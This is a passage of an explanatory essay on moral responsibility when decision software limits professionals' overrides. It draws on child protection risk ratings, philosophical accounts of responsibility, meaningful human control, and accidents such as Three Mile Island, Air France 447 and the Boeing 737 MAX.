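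Child protection involves both kinds of decision. An agency can check its records to see whether a family came back to the service within two years, so it could in principle defend a locked risk level by showing how well the tool predicts this. The decision to remove a child from home also depends on how to weigh safety against family life, and no record of predictions could settle that. Moor holds that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values or the priorities among them.

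Moor argues that because computers cannot be morally or legally responsible, people have a continuing duty to ask how competent the computer is, how that competence has been shown, and why using it is better than using a human. This duty remains when an organisation removes a practitioner's power to override the computer, but the practitioner may no longer be the right person to carry it out.

Kuflik's fuller account of the duty, in *Computers in control*, separates six senses of "responsible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them as causing an outcome, performing a function in a system, being morally accountable, being a responsible person (as a term of praise), having the duties of a role, and having oversight. These distinctions let Kuflik ask how many functions and duties accountable people may responsibly hand to a computer without keeping oversight themselves.

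Kuflik argues that people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether human or computer, but cannot reasonably give up "background-oversight" responsibility. They must be ready to review, at least periodically, whether the expert is working as authorised, and to withdraw the authority if necessary. This oversight differs from overriding the computer in individual cases. Kuflik compares it with how people deal with experts such as doctors. A patient may follow a doctor's advice without questioning each prescription, but can still change doctors.

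A hospital could therefore block overrides responsibly if someone regularly reviews the block and can remove it. A frontline practitioner usually can't do either. If a department says its caseworkers provide human oversight of a tool that they can't correct or withdraw, they are responsible for oversight in name only. Kuflik also warns that people become more fallible if they lose touch with the experience and insight behind a program's design. This is a practical problem for reviewers because, after years of blocked overrides, few staff may know how to make the decision without the tool.

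### Agreeing with a rating that nobody could change

A caseworker who disagrees with a rating but can't override it has a good excuse for the harm it causes. It's less clear that being unable to override the rating also excuses a caseworker who agrees with it.

Many philosophers have thought that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) argues in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that this principle is false. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, and will force him to if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black played no part in what he did. Frankfurt adds that a machine could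 take Black's place.

Suppose three caseworkers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each sign a rating that the software has locked at high. Ana visited the family, concluded that the risk was high and would have entered that rating anyway. Ben concluded that the risk was low but signed because the software accepted no other rating. Chloe looked at the rating and signed without forming a view.

Frankfurt proposes that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. This principle excuses Ben but not Ana. Chloe's case depends on what she would have done if she had been free to choose. If she would have signed any rating the software showed her, the lock doesn't explain her signature and so doesn't excuse it.

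Ana's case doesn't exactly match Frankfurt's example, because Jones's own decision produces his action, whereas the software would have rated the family high whatever Ana thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) separates responsibility for actions from responsibility for their consequences. Even if Frankfurt is right about actions, people may not be responsible for a consequence they could not have prevented. Ana would then be responsible for endorsing the rating, but not for the family having it.

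Philosophers also disagree about responsibility for consequences. Rowe imagines someone who throws a switch and sends a train down a track where it kills a dog. Rowe holds this person responsible for the death, even though someone else would have thrown the switch if they hadn't. But that person did cause the death, while Ana's agreement made no difference to the rating.

Failures to act raise a separate problem. The encyclopedia gives the example of Bob, who sees a man being robbed and decides not to call the police because he thinks it isn't worth the trouble. He doesn't know that every phone in the city is dead. He seems not to be responsible for failing to call, but he may be responsible for failing to try. Similarly, a caseworker might think a rating is wrong but not bother to change it, not knowing that the software would have blocked the change. The caseworker isn't responsible for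 leaving the rating in place, but may well be responsible for not trying to change it.

Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's conclusion. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the reply that Jones had a small alternative, since he could have shown the sign that would have made Black step in. Ana had a similar alternative, because she could have tried to change the rating and been refused. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that Frankfurt's stories should not persuade anyone who starts from the commonsense principle. On that principle, Ana is no more responsible for the locked rating than Ben is, though she may still be responsible for the judgement she reached on her own.

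An agency can't tell from the signatures who agreed with a rating, because all three files look the same. To find out, it could record attempts to change a locked rating, or ask caseworkers for their own view before the software shows them the result. Asking first would also require Chloe to form a view.

### Wallace's duty to use proven tools

In these arguments, practitioners mostly have no choice about relying on software. Wallace asks whether they ought to rely on it. In 2010 Wallace accepted that practitioners have a moral obligation to adopt decision-making technology, but argued that its advantages could not make up for the loss of practitioners' accountability. By 2013 Wallace thought that practitioners could get the benefits and keep their own judgement if they worked together.

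The later position starts from a qualified duty to use tools that have proved better than unaided judgement. Practitioners owe their clients the best assessment they can make, so even a moderate improvement creates the duty, and a personal preference for older methods does not cancel it. The duty does not apply if the evidence for a tool is inadequate, the organisation has introduced it badly or staff have had too little training. In those cases practitioners should formally raise their concerns.

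Wallace answers the objection that experts do not need such tools by citing CareTrack, an Australian study from 2012. Clinicians used the recommended risk assessment tools for diabetes, stroke and pneumonia in less than 2% of the cases where the tools would have been appropriate. They followed the recommended treatment for high blood pressure in slightly less than half of cases. Experience alone evidently did not lead them to follow good practice.

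Practitioners must also check each assessment. They should ask whether evidence supports using the tool for this kind of client, whether someone completed it carefully, whether the result is fair and whether the recommended action would be good for the client. A tool may correctly rate a child as at risk even though removing the child would do more harm than leaving them at home. These checks can bring back the biases the tool was meant to control, as Wallace acknowledges, because practitioners looking for grounds to override it often have to rely on intuition.

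Wallace thinks practitioners who disagree with a Structured Decision Making result should argue for an override rather than adjust their answers to get the result they want. This is good advice where the agency allows the override. In California, a caseworker who thinks the first risk level is too high has no such override. The honest options are to explain why they are departing from the recommended response and to press for a rule change.

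Wallace's solution to the wider problem comes from Aristotle's *politikê*, which Wallace interprets as collective practical wisdom. Practitioners with different strengths and weaknesses discuss difficult cases and decide together whether an assessment is fair and good for the client. They can notice one another's biases and help one another resist the moral buffer. They can also explain and defend a decision better than one person could, which answers part of Wallace's earlier complaint about accountability.

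Collaborative practice doesn't answer the complaint about control. Software that blocks one caseworker from lowering a rating also blocks a team of ten, and the people who set the thresholds may ignore the team's conclusions. Group decisions can also make each member feel less responsible, as the Queensland practitioner said of team leaders who signed off on everything. Collaborative practice makes responsibility more real only if the group's conclusions have some effect on what the organisation does.

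### What stronger AI changes

The case for deference gets stronger as tools improve. In 2025 Microsoft tested a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that the system diagnosed up to 85% of them correctly. The 21 doctors in the comparison got 19.9% right, but they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*).

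That comparison was unfair to the doctors, but routinely overriding a system can cause many extra errors even when its lead over them is smaller. As an invented example, suppose a system gets 80 of every 100 hard cases right, and doctors who can look things up and consult colleagues get 50.

The system is wrong in 20 of these cases, so the doctors alone can be right in at most 20. If they are right in all 20, the system is also right in the other 30 cases they diagnose correctly, and it alone is right in 50. Doctors who overrode the system whenever they disagreed with it would therefore lose at least 2.5 correct diagnoses for each one they gained.

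A doctor who defers to such a system and turns out to be wrong can make a strong case that deferring was reasonable. Moor's argument for blocking overrides also becomes more persuasive. But the doctor also comes closer to van den Hoven's enslaved user, because they will less often have good enough independent reasons to disagree.

Doctors in real clinics may have information about a patient that the system lacks, but extra information doesn't always improve their judgement. In the meta-analysis of 136 studies that Wallace cites, clinicians had more information than the statistical method in seven of the eight studies where they did better. Across all the studies, however, clinicians fell further behind when they had data from interviews. Having met the family is therefore a weak reason to override a good tool, but knowing a specific fact that the tool leaves out, such as that the grandmother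 moved in last week, is a much stronger one.

Results from medical diagnosis are also weak evidence about child protection, because the tools there make forecasts and how to respond to a risk depends partly on values.

If deferring to the system is nearly always the best policy, removing the practitioner's other options may seem sensible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. They analysed data from 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on their group, they could choose from all six, or a simulated AI system had greyed out the less suitable actions and left four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

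Participants with only one action available felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about the situation, but they made faster and more accurate decisions. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six but were not significantly more accurate, so in this experiment safety improved only when people no longer had a meaningful choice.

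The participants were not professionals and no real drone was at risk, so the effect could be different in a hospital or a child protection office. The study also measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were.

Participants with only one available action could still reject it, but people in all the groups rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that the option to reject was a "pseudo-choice", since doing nothing could not save the drone. They warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices so that users seem to have some control, and argue that such choices do not make anyone morally responsible.

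California's one-way rule can create a similar pseudo-choice. The caseworker for the family with the grandmother may feel responsible for choosing between the two remaining levels, even though they believe neither is right.

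## The responsibility of designers and of organisations that set the rules

The caseworker for the family with the grandmother could choose only from risk levels that someone else had selected. Whoever selected those levels had more control over the family's rating than the caseworker did, which suggests that they should bear more of the responsibility for it.

### Deciding by threshold

Parole, the early release of prisoners, illustrates the argument. Wallace describes risk assessments that use the offence, earlier record, personal history and behaviour in prison to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. They leave out the prisoner's chances of keeping up family relationships or finding work. But Wallace also cites a 2009 study in which high-risk violent offenders were 30% less likely to reoffend if they were prepared for release and then received social assistance, vocational training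 and support from caseworkers and mentors. A parole officer who knows that a prisoner has such support is in much the same position as the caseworker who knows about the grandmother.

The designer chooses what the software counts, but someone must also choose the score at which a prisoner stays in prison. In an invented example, 300 prisoners fall into three equal groups, with a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of reoffending if released.

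| Refuse parole when the risk is above | Stay in prison | Stay, but would not have reoffended | Go free and reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 10 |

Moving the threshold from 40% to 20% stops 30 prisoners from reoffending but keeps another 70 in prison who would not have reoffended. The predictions don't show which threshold is better. By the formula that gave the caseworker's limit for closing a referral, a threshold of 20% makes sense if releasing someone who reoffends is four times as bad as holding someone who wouldn't, and 40% makes sense if it is one and a half times as bad. Whoever sets the threshold decides for all 300 prisoners how much a prisoner's freedom counts against public safety, and an official who has to apply it has no part in that judgement.

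But this person has already made every decision only if the threshold binds the official and the official can't affect the score. Staff in Allegheny County could depart from the high-risk preset and often did, so the people who set the cut-off there chose a default and left many outcomes to staff. Caseworkers who adjust their answers also take back some of the control that a threshold seems to remove.

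### How discretion moved to the people who write the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how this power moved within Dutch government agencies. The political scientist Michael Lipsky's term "street-level bureaucrat" refers to a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over what they receive or how they are penalised.

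The officials who once awarded Dutch student grants fitted this description. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and at first mainly stored records and printed decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's result. They were formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the result.

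The officials' responsibility looks nominal, although their power to reject a proposal could have been real if they had the time and knowledge to use it. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer made the decisions. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. Full automation ended the officials' nominal responsibility by removing them from the decision.

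The officials' discretion passed to system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who had to turn the law into an algorithm, decide how to define vague terms and choose which processes to connect. For example, they had to choose one interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected it. A designer's misreading of a rule can make every similar case wrong, not just the cases a single official handles.

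Legislatures, as well as designers, set limits on what practitioners can override. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver convincingly showed that a road sign had been missing. After the Netherlands moved these fines into an automated system in 1990, the law no longer allowed the reduction and the collection agency had no means of making it. The legislature was therefore as responsible for this rigidity as anyone who wrote the software.

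Bovens and Zouridis don't want to restore the old discretion. Automation removed officials' personal biases, and they cite research in which legal quality improved strongly when expert systems fully supported the decisions. Most errors occurred when the system gave only partial support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. They suggest that the old discretion and full automation may both be better than having an official work through a screen, which is roughly how most practitioners who use decision tools work.

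The comparison has limits, because Bovens and Zouridis restrict their argument to agencies that handle thousands of routine cases under detailed rules. In their update, *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) make no claim about social work, though they think some of the same trends are visible there. Their argument fits a scored risk level well, since a computer can apply points and cut-offs, but it fits the decision to remove a child much less well, because somebody has to weigh safety against family life.

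### What each party controls

"The people behind the software" is too vague a target for blame, because they control different things.

| Party | Can usually change | Often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Questions, points, predictors, defaults and the exceptions the software can record | Knowledge of the individual case |
| Deploying organisation | Whether and why staff use the tool, thresholds, override rules, workload and training | Knowledge of how a complex model produces its scores |
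| Supervisor | Approval of a permitted override, and whether an objection reaches senior staff | Power over the rule itself |

In the grandmother's case, the designer could add a question about relatives who help with the children. The department could instead let caseworkers lower the level, as North Carolina does. The supervisor can do neither, but can pass the caseworker's objection to people who can. A supervisor who receives the same objection from ten caseworkers and never reports it has real responsibility for that omission.

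The party that sets a score threshold may not be the one that knows what the score measures. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, describe a hypothetical employer that uses AI to screen job applicants. The software, trained on data about the employer's current staff and their performance reviews, scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer controls who goes through to the next round by setting the pass mark, but it gets no explanation of how the software calculates the scores, so it does not know what it is selecting for.

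Ministers and senior managers can have nominal responsibility too. Zouridis and colleagues note that in the Netherlands they must still approve any new application or link between systems, so they formally control what the engineers do. But in the child benefit and income tax systems the study examined, even IT experts couldn't separate the decision rules from the old software around them. The computer decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. A minister who answers for those decisions may have no practical way to find out which rules produced them. Unlike a caseworker, though, the minister can still order a review or refuse to keep using a system that nobody can explain.

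### Objections to holding them responsible

Software usually has many contributors, and each can blame the others. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this "problem of many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and claiming ownership of software while disclaiming responsibility for how well it works.

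Nissenbaum answers the objection by separating accountability from liability. Liability involves finding someone to take the blame and compensate the victim, and once someone is found, the others may escape. Accountability applies to everyone connected with the harm, so adding contributors doesn't reduce what each has to answer for. The department can explain why caseworkers may not lower a risk level, and the designer can explain why the form has no question about relatives who help. This works well when the contributions are easy to separate. It is harder when several failures combine, as with the Therac-25, but each contributor can still explain what they did.

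Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, go further and argue that responsibility arises from the relations within a whole network and does not belong to separate actors. Their example is a composite case of a boy, Noah, whose hygiene habits during the COVID-19 pandemic developed into obsessive-compulsive disorder. His family can join a study of a wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate and alerts him when his stress rises. His therapists depend on technicians, his parents and sensor data that they only partly understand.

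This describes well how hard it is for any one person to make the wristband safe. It is less convincing for a blocked override, because an identifiable department has chosen to forbid lower ratings. Attributing the result to a network could hide that choice. Kropp and Renner also observe that responsibility becomes more fragmented when a network is poorly coordinated. That is a reason to give someone the job of coordinating it, and the deploying organisation is usually the only party in contact with all the others.

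Designers can also object that they are too far from the individual case. The encyclopedia retells an example from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, in which a programmer had to write software to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole. The programmer did this without considering that a patient might be underneath. A technician later set the device to table height while a patient was still on the table, and the device crushed the patient to death.

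Gotterbarn argues that computing professionals have a moral duty to think about such possibilities, even if the law doesn't require it. The programmer could not have known about that patient but could have known that X-ray machines have patients near them. Similarly, no designer of a child protection form could know that a particular grandmother moved in last week, but any of them could know that relatives sometimes move in. Designers' distance from the case excuses them for not knowing the particular fact, but not for building a form with nowhere to record facts of that kind.

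Designers have a better defence when people use their products in ways they did not foresee. One question in the encyclopedia is whether makers of mobile phones should have anticipated their use in roadside bombs. Kirsten Martin, a business ethicist, proposes that a company that sells software for a particular setting is responsible for its ethical effects there. On her proposal, a company that sells risk scores to courts must consider the effects of biased or opaque scores in court.

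When an organisation puts a tool to a new use, much of the responsibility moves from the designer to the organisation. The state department that used the CANS assessment of children's needs to calculate foster payments gave caseworkers a financial reason to exaggerate those needs. If the designer neither suggested nor supported that use, the department should answer for the incentive. The designer may still have a duty to speak up after learning about the use.

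Finally, a design doesn't determine how people will use it, which is a good reason not to blame designers for everything their users do. An alcohol lock prevents a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, but some drivers defeated early versions with an air pump. Staff in Queensland used the same child protection tools in very different ways.

The objection gets weaker as the software leaves less room for choice. A designer who provides a warning that doctors can dismiss can fairly say that the doctors decide what to do with it, but this defence isn't available for a block that doctors cannot lift, because the block removes that choice. Doctors could still get around the block by entering false data, but an organisation can hardly defend a rule by saying that its staff could have lied.

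### Holding the software accountable

Holding the software itself accountable might be simpler than dividing responsibility among people. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) separate accountability from responsibility, so that software can be accountable without being responsible. On their view, a program can be a moral agent without free will or mental states. It must be able to respond to its surroundings, change its state without an outside stimulus, and change the rules that govern those changes. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which someone describes it.

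Floridi and Sanders compare a program that behaves badly to a dog that damages property. People correct the dog without thinking it morally responsible, and they could similarly modify or delete the program. Floridi and Sanders see an advantage in no longer having to find a human culprit at any cost.

Many of the tools that limit practitioners would not be moral agents even on this generous definition. A form that adds up fixed points, for example, can't change its own rules. The Dutch tax authorities' self-learning fraud model comes closer to meeting the definition.

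Wallace rejects the proposal even for more capable systems, arguing that moral agency requires more than Floridi and Sanders recognise. Drawing on the philosophers Kenneth Himma and Bernard Gert, Wallace holds that moral agents must be conscious, understand right and wrong, and be able to act on their own moral beliefs. The proposal also doesn't meet Wallace's definition of accountability. Re-engineering a tool can remedy a cause of the harm without anyone acknowledging the harm or answering the people harmed, such as a family that wants to know why the agency called it high risk.

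Blaming the software may also protect people who should be held responsible. Wallace discusses a robot that lifts patients and determines on its own when its grip is secure. If the robot drops someone and is blamed for it, its users, sponsors and developers escape some of the responsibility.

*Accountability and computer decision systems* (Johnson and Mulvey, 1995) brought the subject to a magazine for computing professionals. In a later reply to Floridi and Sanders, Johnson argued that computers act on purposes that come from their designers and users. Treating a computer as an independent moral agent draws attention away from those people and leaves open who should make amends. Somebody also has to modify or delete the faulty program, so treating the computer as a moral agent still depends on people accepting responsibility for the program.

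### Delegation

A manager who delegates a task gives up direct control over it but usually still has to answer for the result. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) applies this idea to machines that act without direct human control.

In one of Porter's examples, a care home manager, David, introduces robots that help residents stand up. The robots adapt to each person's preferences. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and injure his shoulders and wrists. Nobody could control the robot at that moment, and nobody had foreseen what it would do.

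Porter traces responsibility to the people who delegated the task to the robot on site and to those who designed, constrained and approved the robot for it. The harm is attributable to both groups, so others can fairly ask them to justify their decisions. They also deserve blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the purpose did not justify the risk they imposed. David might have to answer for Tom's injury without deserving blame, because the robots spare staff exhausting work and experts helped to make them safe.

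On this account, it matters who chose to delegate a task to decision software. A doctor who decides to consult an optional diagnostic program has delegated part of the work. The caseworker with the locked rating hasn't, because the department gave the rating to the software and required the caseworker to use it. The caseworker is still responsible for the accuracy of the information in the form, but not for the choice to make the form's rating final. A hospital that installs a hard stop has likewise delegated to software the power to refuse an order.

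Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, reaches a similar view by treating people and machines as unequal partners. People start the machine, supervise it and can stop it, so it acts under their authority. The machine's unpredictability does not excuse them, because someone who knowingly uses dangerous equipment controlled by a random process can be responsible for the harm it does.

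Nyholm compares two crashes in 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, the company accepted some responsibility. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck and its driver died, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible", though it also promised to improve the sensors that had missed the truck. A company can't give users control just by saying they have it. When a risk rating is locked, the practitioner doesn't even have authority over the software, because the department uses it to restrict what the practitioner can do.

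### Meaningful human control and the hard stop

The term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Jeroen van den Hoven, who made the argument about epistemically dependent users, and his fellow philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio gave it two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare it to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to the temperature, not the humidity. The encyclopedia's example of a failure is a program meant to warn a farmer about wolves. Its training pictures showed wolves in snow and huskies in towns, so it learned to recognise snow. It will miss a wolf in a town because it doesn't track the farmer's reason for using it.

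Tracing requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it does and might do. It also allows responsibility to rest on an earlier decision. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

A hard stop on the two drugs in the Philadelphia trial, warfarin and an antibiotic, can illustrate both conditions. The block is meant to prevent bleeding, but the needs of patients who must take both drugs also matter morally. If the software rejects every such order and nobody can lift the block, it responds to the drug combination and not to the patient's needs, so it fails the tracking condition for patients who need an exception.

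A pharmacist who can lift the block changes this, because the pharmacist is part of the system and can respond to the patient's needs, but only if they answer the phone in time. In the trial, clinicians could get past the block themselves, but for four patients the system still responded too slowly to the right reasons.

To meet the tracing condition, the hospital should be able to name someone who knows why the block exists, when it is likely to be wrong and how its errors affect patients. A committee that chose the rule, tested it and reviews complaints could meet this condition. A hospital fails it if the block came as a default setting in purchased software and nobody involved understands its effects. The unplanned change that made one hospital's doctors order more detailed blood counts suggests how easily this can happen.

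Both conditions for meaningful human control can hold while the doctor has no control, because the system can track policymakers' reasons and the person who understands it can be its designer. A hospital could therefore be right that a hard stop is under meaningful human control but still be mistaken in treating the prescribing doctor as the human in control.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add four practical properties. One addresses this problem directly by requiring that a person's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system. Another is an explicit link between what the AI does and people who know they are morally responsible for it. The third is a clear statement of the morally significant situations in which the system should operate. For the drug block, the hospital would have to state which patients the rule is for and which need another route. The last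 is that people and AI should have compatible representations of the situation. The doctor's and the software's representations are not compatible if the software has no place for the reason a patient needs both drugs.

The theory is less helpful when people disagree about which reasons matter most. The hospital may care most about preventing bleeding across thousands of patients, while the doctor cares most about treating an infection in one patient. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons but doesn't rank them. Someone has to decide whose judgement prevails, and that person should answer for the choice.

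### What a usable override needs

An organisation can match responsibility to control by giving practitioners more control or by expecting them to answer for less. If it wants them to answer for the result, they need an override they can use in practice.

Practitioners need enough time to notice a problem and act on it. Twelve seconds may be enough to read a name on a list but not to investigate why it is there. The delay caused by a hard stop can be dangerous, so a hospital needs someone who can lift the block at night, or an emergency route that lets the doctor treat first and explain afterwards.

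Practitioners also need information about the case, which Allegheny County's staff had, and information about the tool, which the Dutch benefits officials lacked. They should at least know which facts the score includes and how it performs for people similar to the one in the case, because an override made without that knowledge is little better than a guess.

Practitioners need the authority to make the change they think is right, which California's one-way rule often denies them. The change must also reach everyone who will rely on the result. Zouridis and colleagues found Dutch systems in which staff could not delete a wrong decision once the software had stored it as a code. They could only add a note saying it was inaccurate, and computers in other agencies used the same data. If California let caseworkers lower the first risk level but kept sending the old level to the reunification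 reassessment, the override would correct only the first assessment.

Records should show what the practitioner concluded, what the software returned and who made the final decision. They should cover agreements and refused override attempts as well as successful overrides. If a department sees 200 failed attempts to lower a rating after a relative moved in, it has good evidence that its form doesn't account for that change.

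Practitioners also need protection from automatic blame. If a child comes to harm after a caseworker overrides a score or follows it, a reviewer should ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the caseworker knew. A caseworker who overrides a score without reading the file can still be at fault. But if every override that ends badly counts as misconduct, few people will use even a well-designed override function.

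These requirements follow from the evidence about how practitioners behave, but nobody has tested them together. Making an override easier to use also makes it easier to misuse, so a hospital could reasonably keep a strict block where most overrides are unsound, as they were in the study of doses for outpatients with poor kidney function.

### When the organisation keeps the block

An organisation that keeps a block on overrides takes on the duty to find out when it goes wrong. Rooksby's ombudsmen and anonymous complaints centres would help get warnings past a supervisor who ignores them. These channels may improve the rule for later families but may not help a family whose current rating is wrong.

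Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses, which let citizens point out circumstances that the algorithm doesn't cover or results that are plainly unjust. An agency could also promise that a member of staff will assess a person's situation on request. Either measure would help the family with the grandmother only if the person who hears the appeal can change the rating.

They would also make designers and organisations answer to outsiders. Parliament would review how an agency plans to turn a new law into software, auditors could inspect the systems, and the agency would publish its decision trees and checklists so that citizens could challenge them. Publication works well for a form with printed points but would reveal much less about a model with 800 inputs. For such a model, the agency would also need to publish error rates and the reasons for its thresholds.

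The department should also change what caseworkers sign for. If they can't alter the rating, the department could ask them to certify only that they answered the questions accurately, and give them a separate space for their own assessment. A named manager would then sign for the threshold and for the rule that prevents an override.

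## Who is blamed after harm

When a locked risk rating causes harm, the caseworker is much easier to identify than the people who wrote the rule, because the caseworker's signature is on the file. Who gets blamed depends partly on how much control the caseworker had, but also on how the case first becomes public and what outsiders expect of people who work with machines.

### The moral crumple zone

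A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person who works with an automated system can end up protecting the system in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, and people go on believing that the technology is sound. This can happen without anyone planning it, as a result of how the system divides up the work and how the press describes accidents.

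One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The automatic controls shut the reactor down as planned, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. The automatic system had correctly started those pumps, and more than a third of the core melted after the operators overrode it.

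Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later found problems throughout the plant, but concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish points out that managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the aircraft. The remedy for a stall is to push the nose down. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. Once the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot lowered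 the nose, so the correct action set off the alarm. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

Elish's explanation for this kind of blame starts with how regulators certify an autopilot. They count it as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a failure comes from the way the pilot and the automation interact, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. The same reasoning could apply to a child protection form. If the form added up the points correctly, it counts as having worked, and an agency looking for the error will find only the caseworker to blame.

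Elish also discusses the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. Within days, the local police chief did not rule out charges against the safety driver and said that Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators then reported that the car's own automatic braking, which would probably have prevented the collision, was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. A prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

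The operator is not always blamed. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients, a *New York Times* headline blamed a computer mistake. Elish gives two reasons for this. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients said they were in pain.

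Elish chose a handful of famous accidents to illustrate crumple zones, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. They also suggest when to expect it, such as soon after a widely reported disaster in which the machine did what its designers intended. Elish writes about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, not about how courts assign liability.

### When the operator really did make a mistake

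Elish acknowledges that the operators at Three Mile Island turned off the pumps and that the Air France pilot pulled the nose up. But if every operator of a complicated machine could claim to be a moral crumple zone, people could use the term to excuse carelessness as easily as to identify scapegoating.

Whether an operator deserves blame for a mistake depends on what they could tell was happening and what they could have done about it, and the four accidents differ on both.

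| Accident | What the operator could tell | What the operator could have done | Who took the early blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Almost nothing until patients complained | Little | The machine |
| Three Mile Island | That something was wrong, but a key reading was misleading | Left the pumps on | The operators |
| Air France 447 | That the aircraft was stalling, though the warning came and went | Lowered the nose | The pilots |
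| Uber | That someone was crossing, if watching the road | Braked, if watching the road | The safety driver |

Early blame had some basis, because the operators with the least knowledge escaped it, but it hardly distinguished between the other three cases. The Three Mile Island operators acted reasonably on a false reading, so most of the fault for their decision lies with whoever left out the gauge. The Air France pilots had the information and, at first, enough height to recover, so their responsibility is more real, although years of flying highly automated aircraft had given two of them little practice. The Uber driver had the best opportunity to prevent the harm, but Uber had given the driver the kind of monitoring job that people do badly.

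Another useful test is whether other trained people would have done better in the same position. If most would have made the same mistake, punishing one person won't prevent the next accident. If hardly any would have, the individual is more at fault.

Blaming the operator can be fair and still be a poor explanation of the accident, because it leaves out other causes. The safety driver's inattention doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility. An inquiry into a child's death could likewise find both that a caseworker filled in a form carelessly and that the department had blocked the correction a careful caseworker would have made.

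### Software against pilots: the Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators can seldom find out how other people would have coped with the same emergency. They could after the first of the two 737 MAX crashes, because another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before.

The fault involved MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which Boeing introduced on the 737 MAX. When a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up and the nose at too high an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. A sensor on each side of the aircraft measured this angle, but MCAS used only one sensor at a time.

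On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because an earlier repair had miscalibrated it. When the aircraft took off for Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and once the flaps were up MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After 12 activations, 3 minutes and 40 seconds in all, the crew used two switches to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor, adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel and flew on to Jakarta. Their written report did not mention the shaking column or the switches.

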